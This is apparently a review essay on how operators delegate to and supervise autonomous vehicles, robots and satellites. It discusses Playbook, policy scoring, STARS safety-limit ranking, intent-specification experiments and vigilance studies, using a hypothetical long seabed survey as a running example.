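The Playbook prototype worked with a simulation of several uncrewed F-16s. Its designers intended it for planning on the ground before a flight and were still adapting Playbook for use in flight. According to Miller, operators could give the prototypes plans and specify things to include. Accepting goals would have required a change to the task model, and accepting things to avoid would have required at least an addition to the interface. Operators also couldn't define a new top-level play. This could be a serious gap on a 30-day mission, because the team may need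 a task nobody has named, such as following a gas seep to its source, and would have to build it from smaller pieces during the mission.

Miller and colleagues expected several benefits, including better situation awareness and a more balanced workload, but hadn't yet developed a simulation rich enough to test for these benefits with people. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller still describes the work as proof of concept, without rigorous trials to show what improvement, "if any", there was. The five selections show that a plan can be quick to enter, but not that an operator in a hurry would choose the right five or notice a bad plan that the software had completed.

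### Assumptions nobody states

People can delegate to each other in few words because they share many assumptions. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of a football captain who calls a long pass and doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Miller calls these shared rules and priorities a "backplane", and says that without one, instructions would have to become full computer programs. A machine has only the assumptions that engineers have built into it. Some uncrewed aircraft, for example, return to a set point if they lose the control signal, or raise an alert when fuel runs low.

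Miller wants designers to connect such built-in rules to the interface that takes instructions. If a play would run the fuel down to its minimum, the system should warn the operator before starting. He doesn't count spotting harmful instructions among a subordinate's duties, though he grants that it would help. It would help a great deal on a long mission with few contacts. Suppose an operator on the night shift tells the survey vehicle to rerun three lines, which would use part of the battery reserve. The shore software should check the order before sending it, because once the vehicle has dived, it can't send a question to anyone for six hours.

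Clear instructions also make it easier to find out what went wrong. If the vehicle departs from an order, the operator can ask whether the message arrived, whether the software interpreted it as the operator meant, and whether the vehicle was capable of the task. If the vehicle did only what the order allowed, the fault lies in the order or in an assumption behind it. The next shift can ask these questions only if the interface keeps the original instruction as well as the plan the software made from it.

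### Scoring situations with a policy

A policy is a general statement, made in advance, of how good or bad different outcomes would be. *Policy as an Interaction Method for Decision Support Systems* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2001) describes a policy-based tool for handling diverted airline flights. Miller recommends the method for supervisors who have no single goal or must give orders well ahead of circumstances they can't foresee.

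Each rule in a policy has a condition and a value. To compare two plans, the software predicts the situation each would lead to, checks which rules apply there, and adds up their values. Suppose the survey team gives 6 points for each canyon line, 2 points for each shelf line and −4 points for each hour spent near a fishing fleet, where nets could snag the vehicle. The canyon rule and the fleet rule conflict whenever a fleet is working over the canyon. With six hours until the next contact, the vehicle has time for three lines:

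| Where the fleet is | Plan | Points for lines | Points for hours near the fleet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the whole canyon | Three canyon lines | 18 | −24 (6 hours) | −6 |
| Over the whole canyon | Three shelf lines | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| At one end of the canyon | Three canyon lines | 18 | −8 (2 hours) | 10 |
| At one end of the canyon | Three shelf lines | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Under the policy, the vehicle leaves for the shelf in the first case and stays in the canyon in the second. A fixed plan to finish the canyon first would have kept the vehicle under the nets for six hours in the first case, and a flat ban on going near fleets would have lost the canyon lines in the second. A policy therefore suits orders written weeks in advance, because it handles both cases without anyone having to predict where the fleet will be.

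The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. If an hour near the fleet counts as −2 points instead of −4, the two plans in the first case tie at 6 points each, and few people could say confidently which figure is right. Before launch, the team could test the policy on a dozen imagined situations to see whether they agree with its choices. If no number of canyon lines would justify losing the vehicle, the team should keep that danger out of the policy and enter it as something to avoid, because enough points for good outcomes can outweigh any finite penalty.

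Miller describes a different way to settle conflicts, in a prototype for allocating communications capacity on a battlefield. A commander writes an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request sets its importance. In one example, requests for weather information get an importance of 0.2, but weather requests for a reconnaissance task, from a particular satellite to a particular division, get 0.8. The specific rule has to come first, because it never applies if the general rule is above it. Since both rules are valid, the wrong order need not trigger an error.

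The prototype also allows for several commanders. Each superior can use his or her value as an upper or lower limit on the one from below, take a weighted average of the two, or replace the lower commander's value. In Miller's illustration, a commander rates a request at 0.9, an immediate superior replaces this with 0.5, and the next superior averages that with 0.7 to get 0.6. A marine institute could combine the wishes of its geologists, its biologists and the owner of a borrowed sensor in the same way. But the operator on shift should be able to see the separate values, because a combined value of 0.6 could hide a strong disagreement.

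A system can also use a policy to check people's decisions. *DOGMA* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2002) describes a tool that critiques an airline dispatcher's plan for diverting a flight, using policies the airline has stated. It is meant to raise concerns the dispatcher might overlook, and Miller lists crew scheduling, maintenance, marketing, passengers and finance among the interests involved. In the same way, a survey operator about to order the vehicle out of the canyon could see that the order would lose 18 points under the team's own rules. The operator might still be right, but would have to consider a colleague's priorities first.

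A policy gives no useful guidance on matters its rules don't cover. After the gas-seep report on day 14, the example policy still gives each shelf line 2 points. A broader rule could give extra points for anything that may be gone within a month, but it would work only if the vehicle could recognize such things or be told about them. Miller expects more specific instructions to usually get closer to what a supervisor wants, and he would keep policies for unfamiliar situations. He thought it would be fairly simple to combine a policy with the other four methods, but his group hadn't yet built a system that did so.

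### Ranking safety limits in STARS

A more recent design gives operators control over a spacecraft's safety limits. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, report on STARS, a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In its imaginary mission, one or more small satellites inspect another satellite. A neural network trained in simulation proposes each movement. A separate safety filter, called run time assurance, then allows the movement or alters it to keep within limits such as those on distance, speed, temperature, battery charge and fuel use. One limit keeps sensitive instruments from pointing at the Sun.

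The design shows the limits as a column of tiles. An operator can drag a tile up or down to change its priority, switch a limit off, or type in a new value. A help card explains each limit, and a larger picture shows it in context. For example, the operator can set the minimum battery charge by dragging a mark on the picture. The operator also chooses among networks trained in advance. One might save fuel, while another works more aggressively. A timeline shows when the filter overrode the network and why, for example to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. In Miller's terms, the limits are things to avoid, and their ranking is a simple policy for cases where the satellite can't avoid all of them.

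Giving a ranking a definite effect takes some work. The filter normally looks for the movement closest to the one the network proposed that also respects every limit. Sometimes no such movement exists. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024), a simulation study funded by STARS, solves this by letting the filter break one chosen limit, but only by as much as it needs to keep the others. The researchers first chose the rule that the antenna must face the Earth, because a satellite communicates with ground stations only at certain times. In one run, the satellite broke the antenna rule after about 1,100 seconds and kept its other limits. When the researchers chose the Sun limit instead and started again from the same position, the satellite broke that limit after about 1,800 seconds. According to the text, it kept the antenna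 rule this time, but the plot caption lists the antenna and battery limits as broken too.

The study also ran 5,000 simulations from random starting positions, with slack allowed on the antenna rule, and the satellite stayed within all its other limits in 98.32 per cent of them. But if the filter found no solution, it passed on the original command unchanged, so limits that could not all be met together could remove the protection. Each run allowed slack on only one limit, and the study left slack on several limits to future work. An operator who moves a tile from fourth place to third may reasonably expect the change to matter, and the interface should be able to show when it would.

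Hobbs and colleagues connected the interface to a laboratory where small drones stand in for satellites. The drones fly scaled-down versions of satellite paths inside a cage, and, as *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) explains, an extra filter keeps them from hitting the walls or one another. The published pictures of the screens are mock-ups, however, so some parts of the design are much further along than others:

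| Part of the design | Status in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Choosing a network trained in advance | Connected to the laboratory system |
| Changing a limit's value or priority, or switching it on or off | Connected, with changes taking effect in real time |
| Appearance of the settings window, help card and battery picture | Shown as mock-ups |
| Timeline of overrides | Shown as a mock-up |
| Changing the weight of mission goals during the mission | Studied separately, but not mature enough for the interface |
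| Study with experienced spacecraft operators | Planned |

The laboratory work shows that an operator's change can reach the controller and alter how it behaves. Members of the US Space Force helped refine the design, but their comments do not replace the planned operator study. The timeline, which an operator coming on shift would probably need most, is one of the parts the report shows only as a picture.

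The on/off switches also carry a risk, because switching off a limit might expose unsafe behaviour that the safety filter had been hiding. In earlier STARS training experiments, networks trained with a safety filter could come to depend on it in dangerous situations unless they were penalized each time it intervened. For a limit that obstructs a single manoeuvre, Herrmann's self-ending intervention would be safer than an on/off switch.

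*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard limits, which a spacecraft must never break, from soft ones, which it may break when it has no alternative. It also reports a test in orbit, on a satellite whose network had learned to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the two requirements conflicted, and the satellite turned away from its target to stay clear of the Sun. Engineers had set this priority during training, so the test provides little evidence about whether operators could set such priorities well.

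The researchers also applied monitoring software to the flight data. It predicted worsening performance from about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite lost its target. A monitor like this could let a system warn that it is about to fail in its duty, instead of reporting the failure afterwards. The survey vehicle would need to give much earlier warning, because its operator hears from it only every six hours.

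The same paper recommends testing early prototypes with people, including the controls for setting safety and mission limits, because the results can still influence the rest of the design. The steps it lists for its own satellite include no such test, moving from simulation to the flight processor, then to other flight hardware and into orbit.

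## Experiments on stating intent

Researchers have tested several ways for operators to tell an automated system what they want: setting priorities, queuing actions, calling plays, writing rules and correcting a robot in words. Most of the participants were students who used each method for less than an hour.

### Priorities for a team of four vehicles

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues asked 30 people to supervise four simulated vehicles. Two aircraft and a boat searched for and tracked targets, which a third, armed aircraft could destroy. An automated planner assigned the tasks and proposed a new schedule whenever it found one at least 5 per cent better. The operator identified each target, approved every missile launch, added areas to search, and accepted, rejected or altered the schedules.

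The researchers built three versions of the planning screen and tested each with ten people. In the fixed version, the planner used an objective function that its designers had chosen. The other two let the operator choose among five priorities: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search requests, tracking known targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. The single-priority version allowed only one selection at a time, while the multiple-priority version allowed any combination. Selected priorities had a weight of 1 in the objective function, and unselected ones had a weight of 0.05. Destroying hostile targets instead had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the planner would never plan an attack without permission. The researchers didn't offer finer weights because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little.

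After a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice, each operator ran two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement (orders on what to pursue and when to use force) stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. Under the changing rules, operators first had to search widely and destroy nothing, then search the south, then track every target closely while saving fuel, and finally destroy all hostile targets.

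| Result | Fixed | Single priority | Multiple priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to priorities per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Share of planning sessions with a change | Not possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| People who broke the rules of engagement | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Operators' ratings of their own performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. The single-priority users' one success was finding the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders put searching above everything else. A screen that accepts one priority suits an order like that, but not a later order to track targets, save fuel and destroy hostile targets, in decreasing importance. Four of the ten single-priority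 users complained in writing about the restriction.

The three people who broke the rules destroyed a target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when their orders forbade it. Clare and colleagues think constant switching between priorities probably made such mistakes more likely, although they also mention inexperience and poor training as possible causes. With only three cases, the pattern could be due to chance. If the screens made no difference, three rule-breakers distributed at random among the 30 people would all fall in the same group about 9 per cent of the time.

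The researchers measured situation awareness by sending operators questions about the mission by chat and by checking whether they relabelled unknown targets correctly when new intelligence arrived. Both groups that could change priorities relabelled targets more accurately than the fixed group, with no significant difference between the two. Multiple-priority users also answered the chat questions most accurately, but the reported statistics are inconsistent. Clare and colleagues describe the lead over single-priority users as marginal, yet they list a p-value of 0.013 for that comparison, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and 0.057 for the comparison with the fixed group. This chat result is the experiment's only evidence that several priorities give better awareness than one.

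Being able to change priorities did not seem to overload users. The groups were busy for similar shares of the mission and gave similar ratings of how busy they felt. In the changing mission, multiple-priority users answered two timed chat questions faster than the fixed group, which suggests they had some attention to spare. The groups did not differ in how fast they responded to two requests to create search areas, or in any response times in the unchanging mission.

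### Fewer changes, but no time saved

The drop from 28.3 changes to 12.4 shows that a richer way of stating intent reduces corrections. The experiment did not test whether spending more time on settings also reduces them, because the operators made these changes during the mission and nobody varied how long they prepared.

The reduction is also relative to a rather restrictive alternative, a screen that accepts only one priority, so an operator who wants two things has to keep switching between them. If the survey team could tell its vehicle either to map the canyon or to save battery, but not both, the operator might change the setting at all four contacts each day. A form with two tick boxes would make most of those changes unnecessary and wouldn't take noticeably longer to fill in. Compared with the fixed screen, the multiple-priority screen led to 12.4 more changes per mission and did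 not significantly improve the mission's results.

The average time people spent on the planning screen did not differ significantly among the three groups, so making fewer changes did not save measurable time either. Dividing the changes per mission by the changes per session suggests that both groups who could set priorities opened the screen roughly 30 times in 20 minutes. They presumably opened it to inspect and accept schedules, whether or not they changed a priority. A team that counted only changes in the break-even model would therefore overestimate how much a better form saves.

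The fixed group may have kept up because its members could steer in other ways, by adding search areas or by dragging a task into the schedule to see whether the planner could fit it in. Clare and colleagues also leave open whether letting operators change the weights achieved anything that better fixed weights wouldn't have.

The multiple-priority group rated their own performance highest, although their missions went no better by the researchers' measures. Even so, one member wrote of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." More control may make operators more confident without improving their results, so operators' ratings of their own performance are a poor basis for choosing a survey team's interface.

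### Whose goals a score measures

An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing upfront settings. Six people had up to 15 minutes to plan a mission for several uncrewed aircraft before it began. With some interfaces, they could change the weights on five factors: total target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used. Their instructions encouraged them to get the most target value in the least time.

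An interface that did not let people change the weights produced the best plans when judged by value and time alone. But participants gave their highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control, and trusted its plans more. In discussions afterwards, they confirmed that they had set their own limits on risk and considered factors beyond the two in the instructions.

The operators' plans may have been worse, or the score may have left out something they were right to care about. Suppose the marine institute asks for the largest possible map, but the operator, worried about old fishing nets, puts extra weight on avoiding wrecks and so produces a smaller one. If the institute also wants its vehicle back, the operator has supplied an implicit goal of the kind Linegang and colleagues describe, but if it has already accepted the risk of losing it, the operator has replaced the institute's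 preference with their own. An experiment could distinguish these cases by asking whoever commissioned the mission to judge the finished plans without knowing which interface produced them.

Six participants are too few to settle the question, but larger experiments are also limited by the way they score plans. Researchers need a known goal to score plans against, and once they give everyone that goal, they can no longer observe the main benefit of letting operators state their own. In the four-vehicle experiment, too, the five priorities corresponded directly to the measures the researchers used to judge performance.

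Clare and colleagues also describe a resource-allocation experiment in which people could choose and rank the criteria that a planner used. The resulting plans scored about the same as those made by a more manual method, but took significantly fewer steps to make. A better way of stating intent saved work on this task, which did not involve severe time pressure.

### Queuing several actions for a robot

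An operator who can't write a complete plan may still know the next few steps. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (Senft, Hagenow and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface built for this situation. The user looks through a camera on a robot arm, queues a short series of actions, lets the robot carry them out, and then looks again.

Eighteen engineering students controlled a real arm over a video call, some of them from the other side of the world. They moved boxes, loosened four screws and put them away, found a labelled drawer and counted its contents, and wiped a surface. Each student had 15 minutes with each of three interfaces:

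- With coordinate control, the student typed the position and angle of the robot's hand.
- With point-and-click control, the student chose one action at a time, such as loosening a screw, and entered any angles as numbers.
- With task-level authoring, the student marked an area on the video and queued actions for the objects in it, such as loosening all four screws and moving them to a box. Handles on the picture set positions and angles.

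The robot worked alone for the longest total time with task-level authoring. Uninterrupted stretches of more than ten seconds were also about 26 seconds longer on average than with point-and-click control. Fourteen students preferred task-level authoring, three preferred point-and-click and one preferred typing coordinates. Some used the free time to do something else, and one messaged a friend.

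Task-level authoring did not differ significantly from point-and-click control on workload, usability or the number of tasks completed, although Senft and colleagues had predicted that it would also do better on these measures. Both interfaces did much better than typing coordinates on all three. There was little room for improvement, since students rated both interfaces at around 80 on a 100-point usability scale and reported very low workloads. Queuing actions may also have made the interface harder to use while the handles on the picture made it easier, so that the two effects cancelled out. The experiment introduced both features together, so it can't separate their effects.

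The students completed about as much work either way, so the queue mainly affected when the task required their attention. It gathered several small decisions into one block and left a longer gap afterwards. That gap is useful to someone with other systems to supervise, but the researchers didn't test this by giving the students a second job. Fan-out also depends on interaction time, so 26 more seconds of unattended work wouldn't by itself show that an operator could run more robots.

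The queue also made it easier to keep track of the work, an advantage that could matter more on a long mission. Some students using point-and-click control lost track of the screws and forgot to loosen one or tried to loosen one twice. The task-level interface listed the planned actions beside the video and showed the robot's progress through them. A survey operator who takes over halfway through a series of orders would need the same kind of list.

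No student wrote a complete plan in advance. Senft and colleagues explain that this would have been difficult for the drawer task because the program would have needed loops and conditions to search for the right label, and the robot would have had to read. A person could look for the drawer first and then queue the remaining steps. The results therefore support short plans over single commands when the user can look again within seconds. A survey operator has to wait six hours for the next look, which makes longer plans more attractive but also means a mistaken assumption can cause damage for longer before the operator notices.

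### Trials of plays

An operator who calls a play in Playbook also orders several actions at once. This is attractive partly because it might reduce the number of operators needed. According to *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, a 2018 NASA report, the usual crew was two operators for each uncrewed aircraft, and giving one operator several aircraft significantly increased workload and reduced situation awareness.

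*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against a team of the same size, directing them with plays, by setting waypoints manually, or with both. The researchers concluded that the flexible interface improved performance. The early Playbook prototype had no such test. Miller was also one of the researchers in this study, so a test by an unconnected group would strengthen the evidence.

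Allowing both methods makes sense because setting waypoints for eight robots takes a lot of attention, while a play is quick to call but may not fit the situation. Clare and colleagues accept that Playbook worked in experiments, but suspect that a fixed set of plays is too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. For those, they would rather let operators tell the planner directly what matters. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues suggest, based on four experiments, that changing the type of autonomy during operation may help when the workload or surroundings change.

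A game is a favourable setting for plays because its rules are fixed and designers can write plays to suit them. The survey team would need to know what happens when the closest available play doesn't quite fit the task. If an operator calls "map an area" to follow a gas seep, the vehicle may run parallel lines while the plume drifts out of the area. An experiment could give operators some plays that fit the task well and some that fit poorly, and record how often they notice a poor fit before giving the order.

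### Revising rules by comparing routes

People may find it easier to judge a particular result than to write a good general rule. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 31 people, most of them from an engineering faculty. Each wrote traffic rules for a robot that carries materials around a simulated factory. They could draw one-way or two-way roads, areas to avoid and zones with a lower speed limit. The robot could already avoid obstacles without any rules, but people still wrote between 10 and 38 rules each, 21 on average.

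The software then showed each person up to 20 pairs of routes. Each pair contained the best route so far for that trip and an alternative that might break some of the person's rules. The screen listed each route's duration and the rules it broke.

To learn from the answers, the software gives each rule a weight, measured in time. In simplified form, it assumes that people prefer the route with the lower total cost:

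cost of a route = travel time + weights of the rules it breaks

The robot also earns a credit when it uses roads. Suppose one route obeys every rule and takes 100 seconds, while another breaks a speed limit and takes 70. A person who picks the faster route values that speed limit at less than 30 seconds, and one who picks the slower route values it at 30 seconds or more. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights. The software starts with weights high enough that the robot obeys every rule wherever it can, and at the end it chooses the weights with the highest total that fit the answers.

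Thirty of the 31 people chose at least one alternative over the route their own rules had produced. They chose the alternative in 44 per cent of comparisons and accepted at least one change for 62 per cent of the trips they saw. Under the original rules, the robot's trips took an average of 1.81 times as long as with no rules. After the revision they took 1.55 times as long, a reduction of about 14 per cent. The standard deviation between people fell by about half. People whose rules had slowed the robot most gained the most, partly because the others had less to gain.

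Before seeing the routes, these people evidently didn't know how much they would give up by following their rules. The experiment therefore supports spending some setup time on concrete cases instead of on more rules. For instance, the survey team could compare two simulated tracks before launch, one that stays 2 kilometres from the shipping lane and takes three days, and another that passes within 1 kilometre and takes two. Comparing them could reveal preferences the team had never put into words. Such comparisons wouldn't have helped with the gas seep unless someone had thought to simulate one.

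The revised rules also made the robot less predictable, because it could take more routes. Its freedom, which Wilde and colleagues measured as a share of what it would have had without rules, rose from 0.88 to 0.91. In effect, people gave up some predictability for speed, while Miller and Parasuraman describe giving it up for a lower workload.

It is less certain that the revised rules were what people wanted. The screen showed travel times prominently, which may have made speed seem more important than it would to someone who walks through the factory every day. The researchers also calculated the 14 per cent from planned routes, and didn't ask people later whether they still agreed with their choices. Four of the 31 gave answers that contradicted one another under the software's assumptions. Some people disliked both routes and had to pick the less bad one. Others rejected a route that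 broke one minor rule and one major rule, and couldn't say that they would have accepted breaking only the minor one. Nearly half wanted to edit their rules directly during the comparisons.

Each choice between two pictured routes also reconfigured the system for other trips. A person who accepted a shortcut through a speed-limit zone on one trip lowered the weight of that rule for every trip. On the survey, an operator who approved a shallow track on a calm day could unintentionally relax the depth rule for a day with ships overhead.

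Ten of the participants had used the system once before. Their original rules varied less in how much they slowed the robot, and the comparisons improved those rules less. Wilde and colleagues take this to mean that people learn the consequences of their rules with experience. But this group was too small and had too little experience to show how much an experienced survey team would gain from the comparisons.

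### Corrections in ordinary language

An operator who sees a system doing something wrong can often explain the problem in a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, describes FLEX, software that uses such sentences to make lasting changes to a robot's behavior. The robot scores its possible movements by a list of features, such as its distance from a laptop. After each correction, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) can add a missing feature, broaden one from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that doesn't matter. The robot then uses demonstrations of good movements to learn how much each feature on the edited list matters.

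The researchers tested FLEX on series of five corrections, with different objects on the table each time. In one series, a robot arm carries a full cup of coffee for a user who wants to protect electronic devices:

| Objects on the table | User's correction | Change the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | Go near the bowl (the user wrongly thinks it matters) | Add the bowl |
| The bowl and a laptop | Don't spill on the laptop | Add the laptop |
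| The bowl beside the laptop | Ignore the bowl | Remove the bowl |
| A phone beside the laptop | Good, keep avoiding the laptop | None that the user can see |
| The phone alone | Don't spill on the phone either | Broaden "laptop" to all electronics |

The robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is next to it, and the mistake appears when someone takes the laptop away. A survey vehicle could likewise stay clear of a seabed cable only because the cable runs along a shipping lane that the vehicle must avoid. If the team later lifted the rule about the lane, the vehicle might cross the cable, although nobody had seen it do anything wrong before.

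Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience with robots, used FLEX and two other methods in an hour-long session. One of those two methods can only add features, while the second starts with a long list of features and removes those that seem irrelevant. Participants typed their corrections while watching a simulated arm. They also saw the movement they were supposed to achieve, so the study tested whether they could describe a visible error, not whether they could work out what they wanted.

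A correction can also disturb behaviour that was already right. In a questionnaire, participants judged whether the robot had changed things they didn't want changed, and whether it still did the other parts of the task correctly. On these questions, they rated FLEX significantly better than the method that only adds features (p = 0.047), but its advantage over the method that removes them fell just short of significance (p = 0.074). Participants also thought FLEX understood their intent better than either alternative, but they did not find it significantly easier to use.

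In a more direct check, the researchers tested a simulated robot after each correction on all five arrangements of objects, including the earlier ones. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well on every arrangement, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. They later combined the participants' typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the preference by the end of the series.

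In a separate test of FLEX on simple grid maps, the researchers ran each type of edit by itself 105 times. The language model made errors in 8.6 per cent of the trials for adding, 5.7 per cent for broadening and 3.8 per cent for removing. If such errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one. Some might not affect the robot's movements, and a newer language model might make fewer. But several wrong features could accumulate over a month of corrections, and the phone example shows that watching the robot doesn't reliably reveal them. A survey team would do better to see each proposed edit in words and approve it before it took effect.

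FLEX also has no separate category for a temporary request. "Ignore the bowl now" could mean for the next few minutes, but the software removes the bowl from the list until a later correction puts it back. FLEX does not learn from corrections of degree either. If a user tells the robot to stay even further from the laptop, the software registers that the laptop matters but does not give it more weight. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* adds that the method works less well for personal or surprising preferences, because the language model relies on common sense. A biologist who wants the survey vehicle to approach abandoned fishing nets, which most operators would avoid, might have to explain why.

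## Experiments on monitoring and stepping in

Engineers automate a plant to replace human control, planning and problem solving, but people still have to supervise, adjust and maintain it. Bainbridge (1983) argued in "Ironies of Automation" that this leaves operators to watch for rare faults, which people do badly, and to take over when one occurs, which gets harder as automation takes away their daily practice. Operators of a highly automated plant may therefore need more training than before, for emergencies they almost never see.

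The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Lisanne Bainbridge on both monitoring and taking over. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance indicating that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens, so she wanted an automatic alarm to do the monitoring. To take over, an operator needs an understanding of the process, which develops through use and feedback, and knowledge of its current state, which takes time to build. An operator coming on shift on day 17 of the seabed survey could lack both.

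Researchers have tested the claim about watching much more directly than the claim about lost practice.

### Half an hour of watching

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, gave 22 US soldiers a four-hour simulated drone mission. The soldiers watched a map and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. The map showed 4 events a minute for two hours and 19 a minute for the other two. In the quiet half, the soldiers responded correctly to about 92 per cent of events in the first 15 minutes, 88 per cent in the next 15, and roughly 80 per cent from then on. In the busy half, they averaged about 91 per cent, with no significant decline.

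The timing fits Bainbridge's half hour, but the evidence that quiet work caused the decline is weak. When the researchers analysed both halves together, they found no significant effects on accuracy. The decline appeared only when they analysed the quiet half alone, and it was borderline (p = 0.05). In a second session on another day, accuracy fell in the busy half too. Reaction times don't resolve the question, because the text describes slower responses in the quiet half, but the printed averages are 1.05 seconds for the quiet half and 1.45 for the busy one.

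Four events a minute is also "quiet" only in relative terms. It adds up to 480 events in two hours, four times the number of contacts in the whole 30-day survey. Kelley and colleagues accept that real drone missions often have fewer events than their simulation.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) came closer to the conditions of a real quiet shift. Participants supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, helped by an automated planner that sometimes made poor schedules. They had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, for example to create a search area, label a target or order a vehicle to fire. The researchers filmed them and classified their attention as directed (on the screen), divided (on the screen while eating, for example) or distracted.

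According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, people spent almost half the time distracted, checking their phones, reading books and getting up for snacks. Their ability to stay focused on the task declined over the four hours. The researchers write that reaction times also "generally decreased", which would mean that people reacted faster while paying less attention, but the sentence presents both changes as if performance had worsened.

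The person with the highest score kept her attention on the simulation for most of the session. The second-best participant scored only 1 per cent lower, although he was distracted for almost a third of the time. (A later paper from the same laboratory gives this figure as 45 per cent.) He looked back at the screen often enough to help the planner when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

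The experiment can't support MIT News's conclusion that a little distraction may improve performance, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to be distracted or attentive. The second-best participant may have been a skilled player who would have scored even higher with his phone off. In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, a master's thesis on this experiment, Hart (2010) found that people who gave more attention to the task generally performed better, especially at tracking targets. A safer conclusion is that part-time attention can be good enough when events come ten minutes or more apart and a short delay does little harm.

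Boredom also led people to act when they didn't have to. The simulation needed their input for about 5 per cent of the time, but they kept themselves busy for 11 per cent. Hart found that busier people did better at finding and destroying targets but interfered with the planner's tracking. So when a team counts interventions to decide whether its settings need more work, some of those interventions may have happened only because the operator had nothing else to do. Unnecessary interventions are a greater risk in a system with a permanent link to its operator than in the survey vehicle, which is out of reach between contacts.

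### Chimes for bored operators

A designer could prompt everyone to look back at intervals, which may have worked for the second-best participant. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this idea with nine MIT students in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each student supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days, with only six targets to find per session. In one session, headphones played a doorbell-like chime at a rate that rose and fell. The students could talk to one another, eat, and use laptops and a second monitor.

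The chimes made no significant difference to performance, workload or attention, and scores were, if anything, lower with them. Some students found the chimes confusing because they rang while the students were already working on the simulation. There was also little boredom for the chimes to reduce, as these students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier experiment, and most scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom. They also knew that the top scorer would win a $250 gift card.

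Mkrtchyan and colleagues see some promise in the results of the most distracted student. His attention rose and fell with the number of chimes, and he scored above the group's average in the session with chimes and below it in the session without. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. He was the only one of the nine whose attention varied with the number of chimes to a statistically significant degree. Nine separate tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one such result about 37 per cent of the time even if chimes had no effect.

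The students relaxed quickly, which is a more useful finding for long missions. Their directed attention averaged 64 per cent over both sessions but only 58 per cent in the second. Several explained that they now knew the system and could meet the objectives without watching it so closely. That may have been sensible, but it took only one earlier session to develop.

### Recovering from a fault

Idaho National Laboratory tested what happens when the automation itself lets the operator down. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant, keeping seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. They trained until they could control it by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown.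 They then came back for four days and spent 20 minutes a day with each of four levels of automation:

- At the manual level, the participant did everything.
- At the intermediate level, the system suggested a correction and waited for the participant to confirm it.
- At the adaptable level, the participant could hand any of four parts of the process to the system, provided the system already ran the parts upstream.
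- At the automatic level, the system did everything unless the participant overrode it.

Each 20-minute run included two changes in what customers ordered and two faults. Some faults were automation failures, and in others a pump slowed down without explicit warning.

| Level | Seconds out of range in the minute after a change of order | Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault | Average shutdowns in the minute after a fault |
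|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

More automation helped when orders changed and hurt after a fault, as the lumberjack account predicts. The participants weren't students, but most weren't plant operators either. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that adaptable automation, a form of the delegation Miller recommends, would combine the advantages of both extremes. It did nearly as well as full automation after a change of order but was second worst after a fault. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 101 students who each had an hour, also found no advantage for adaptable over intermediate automation.

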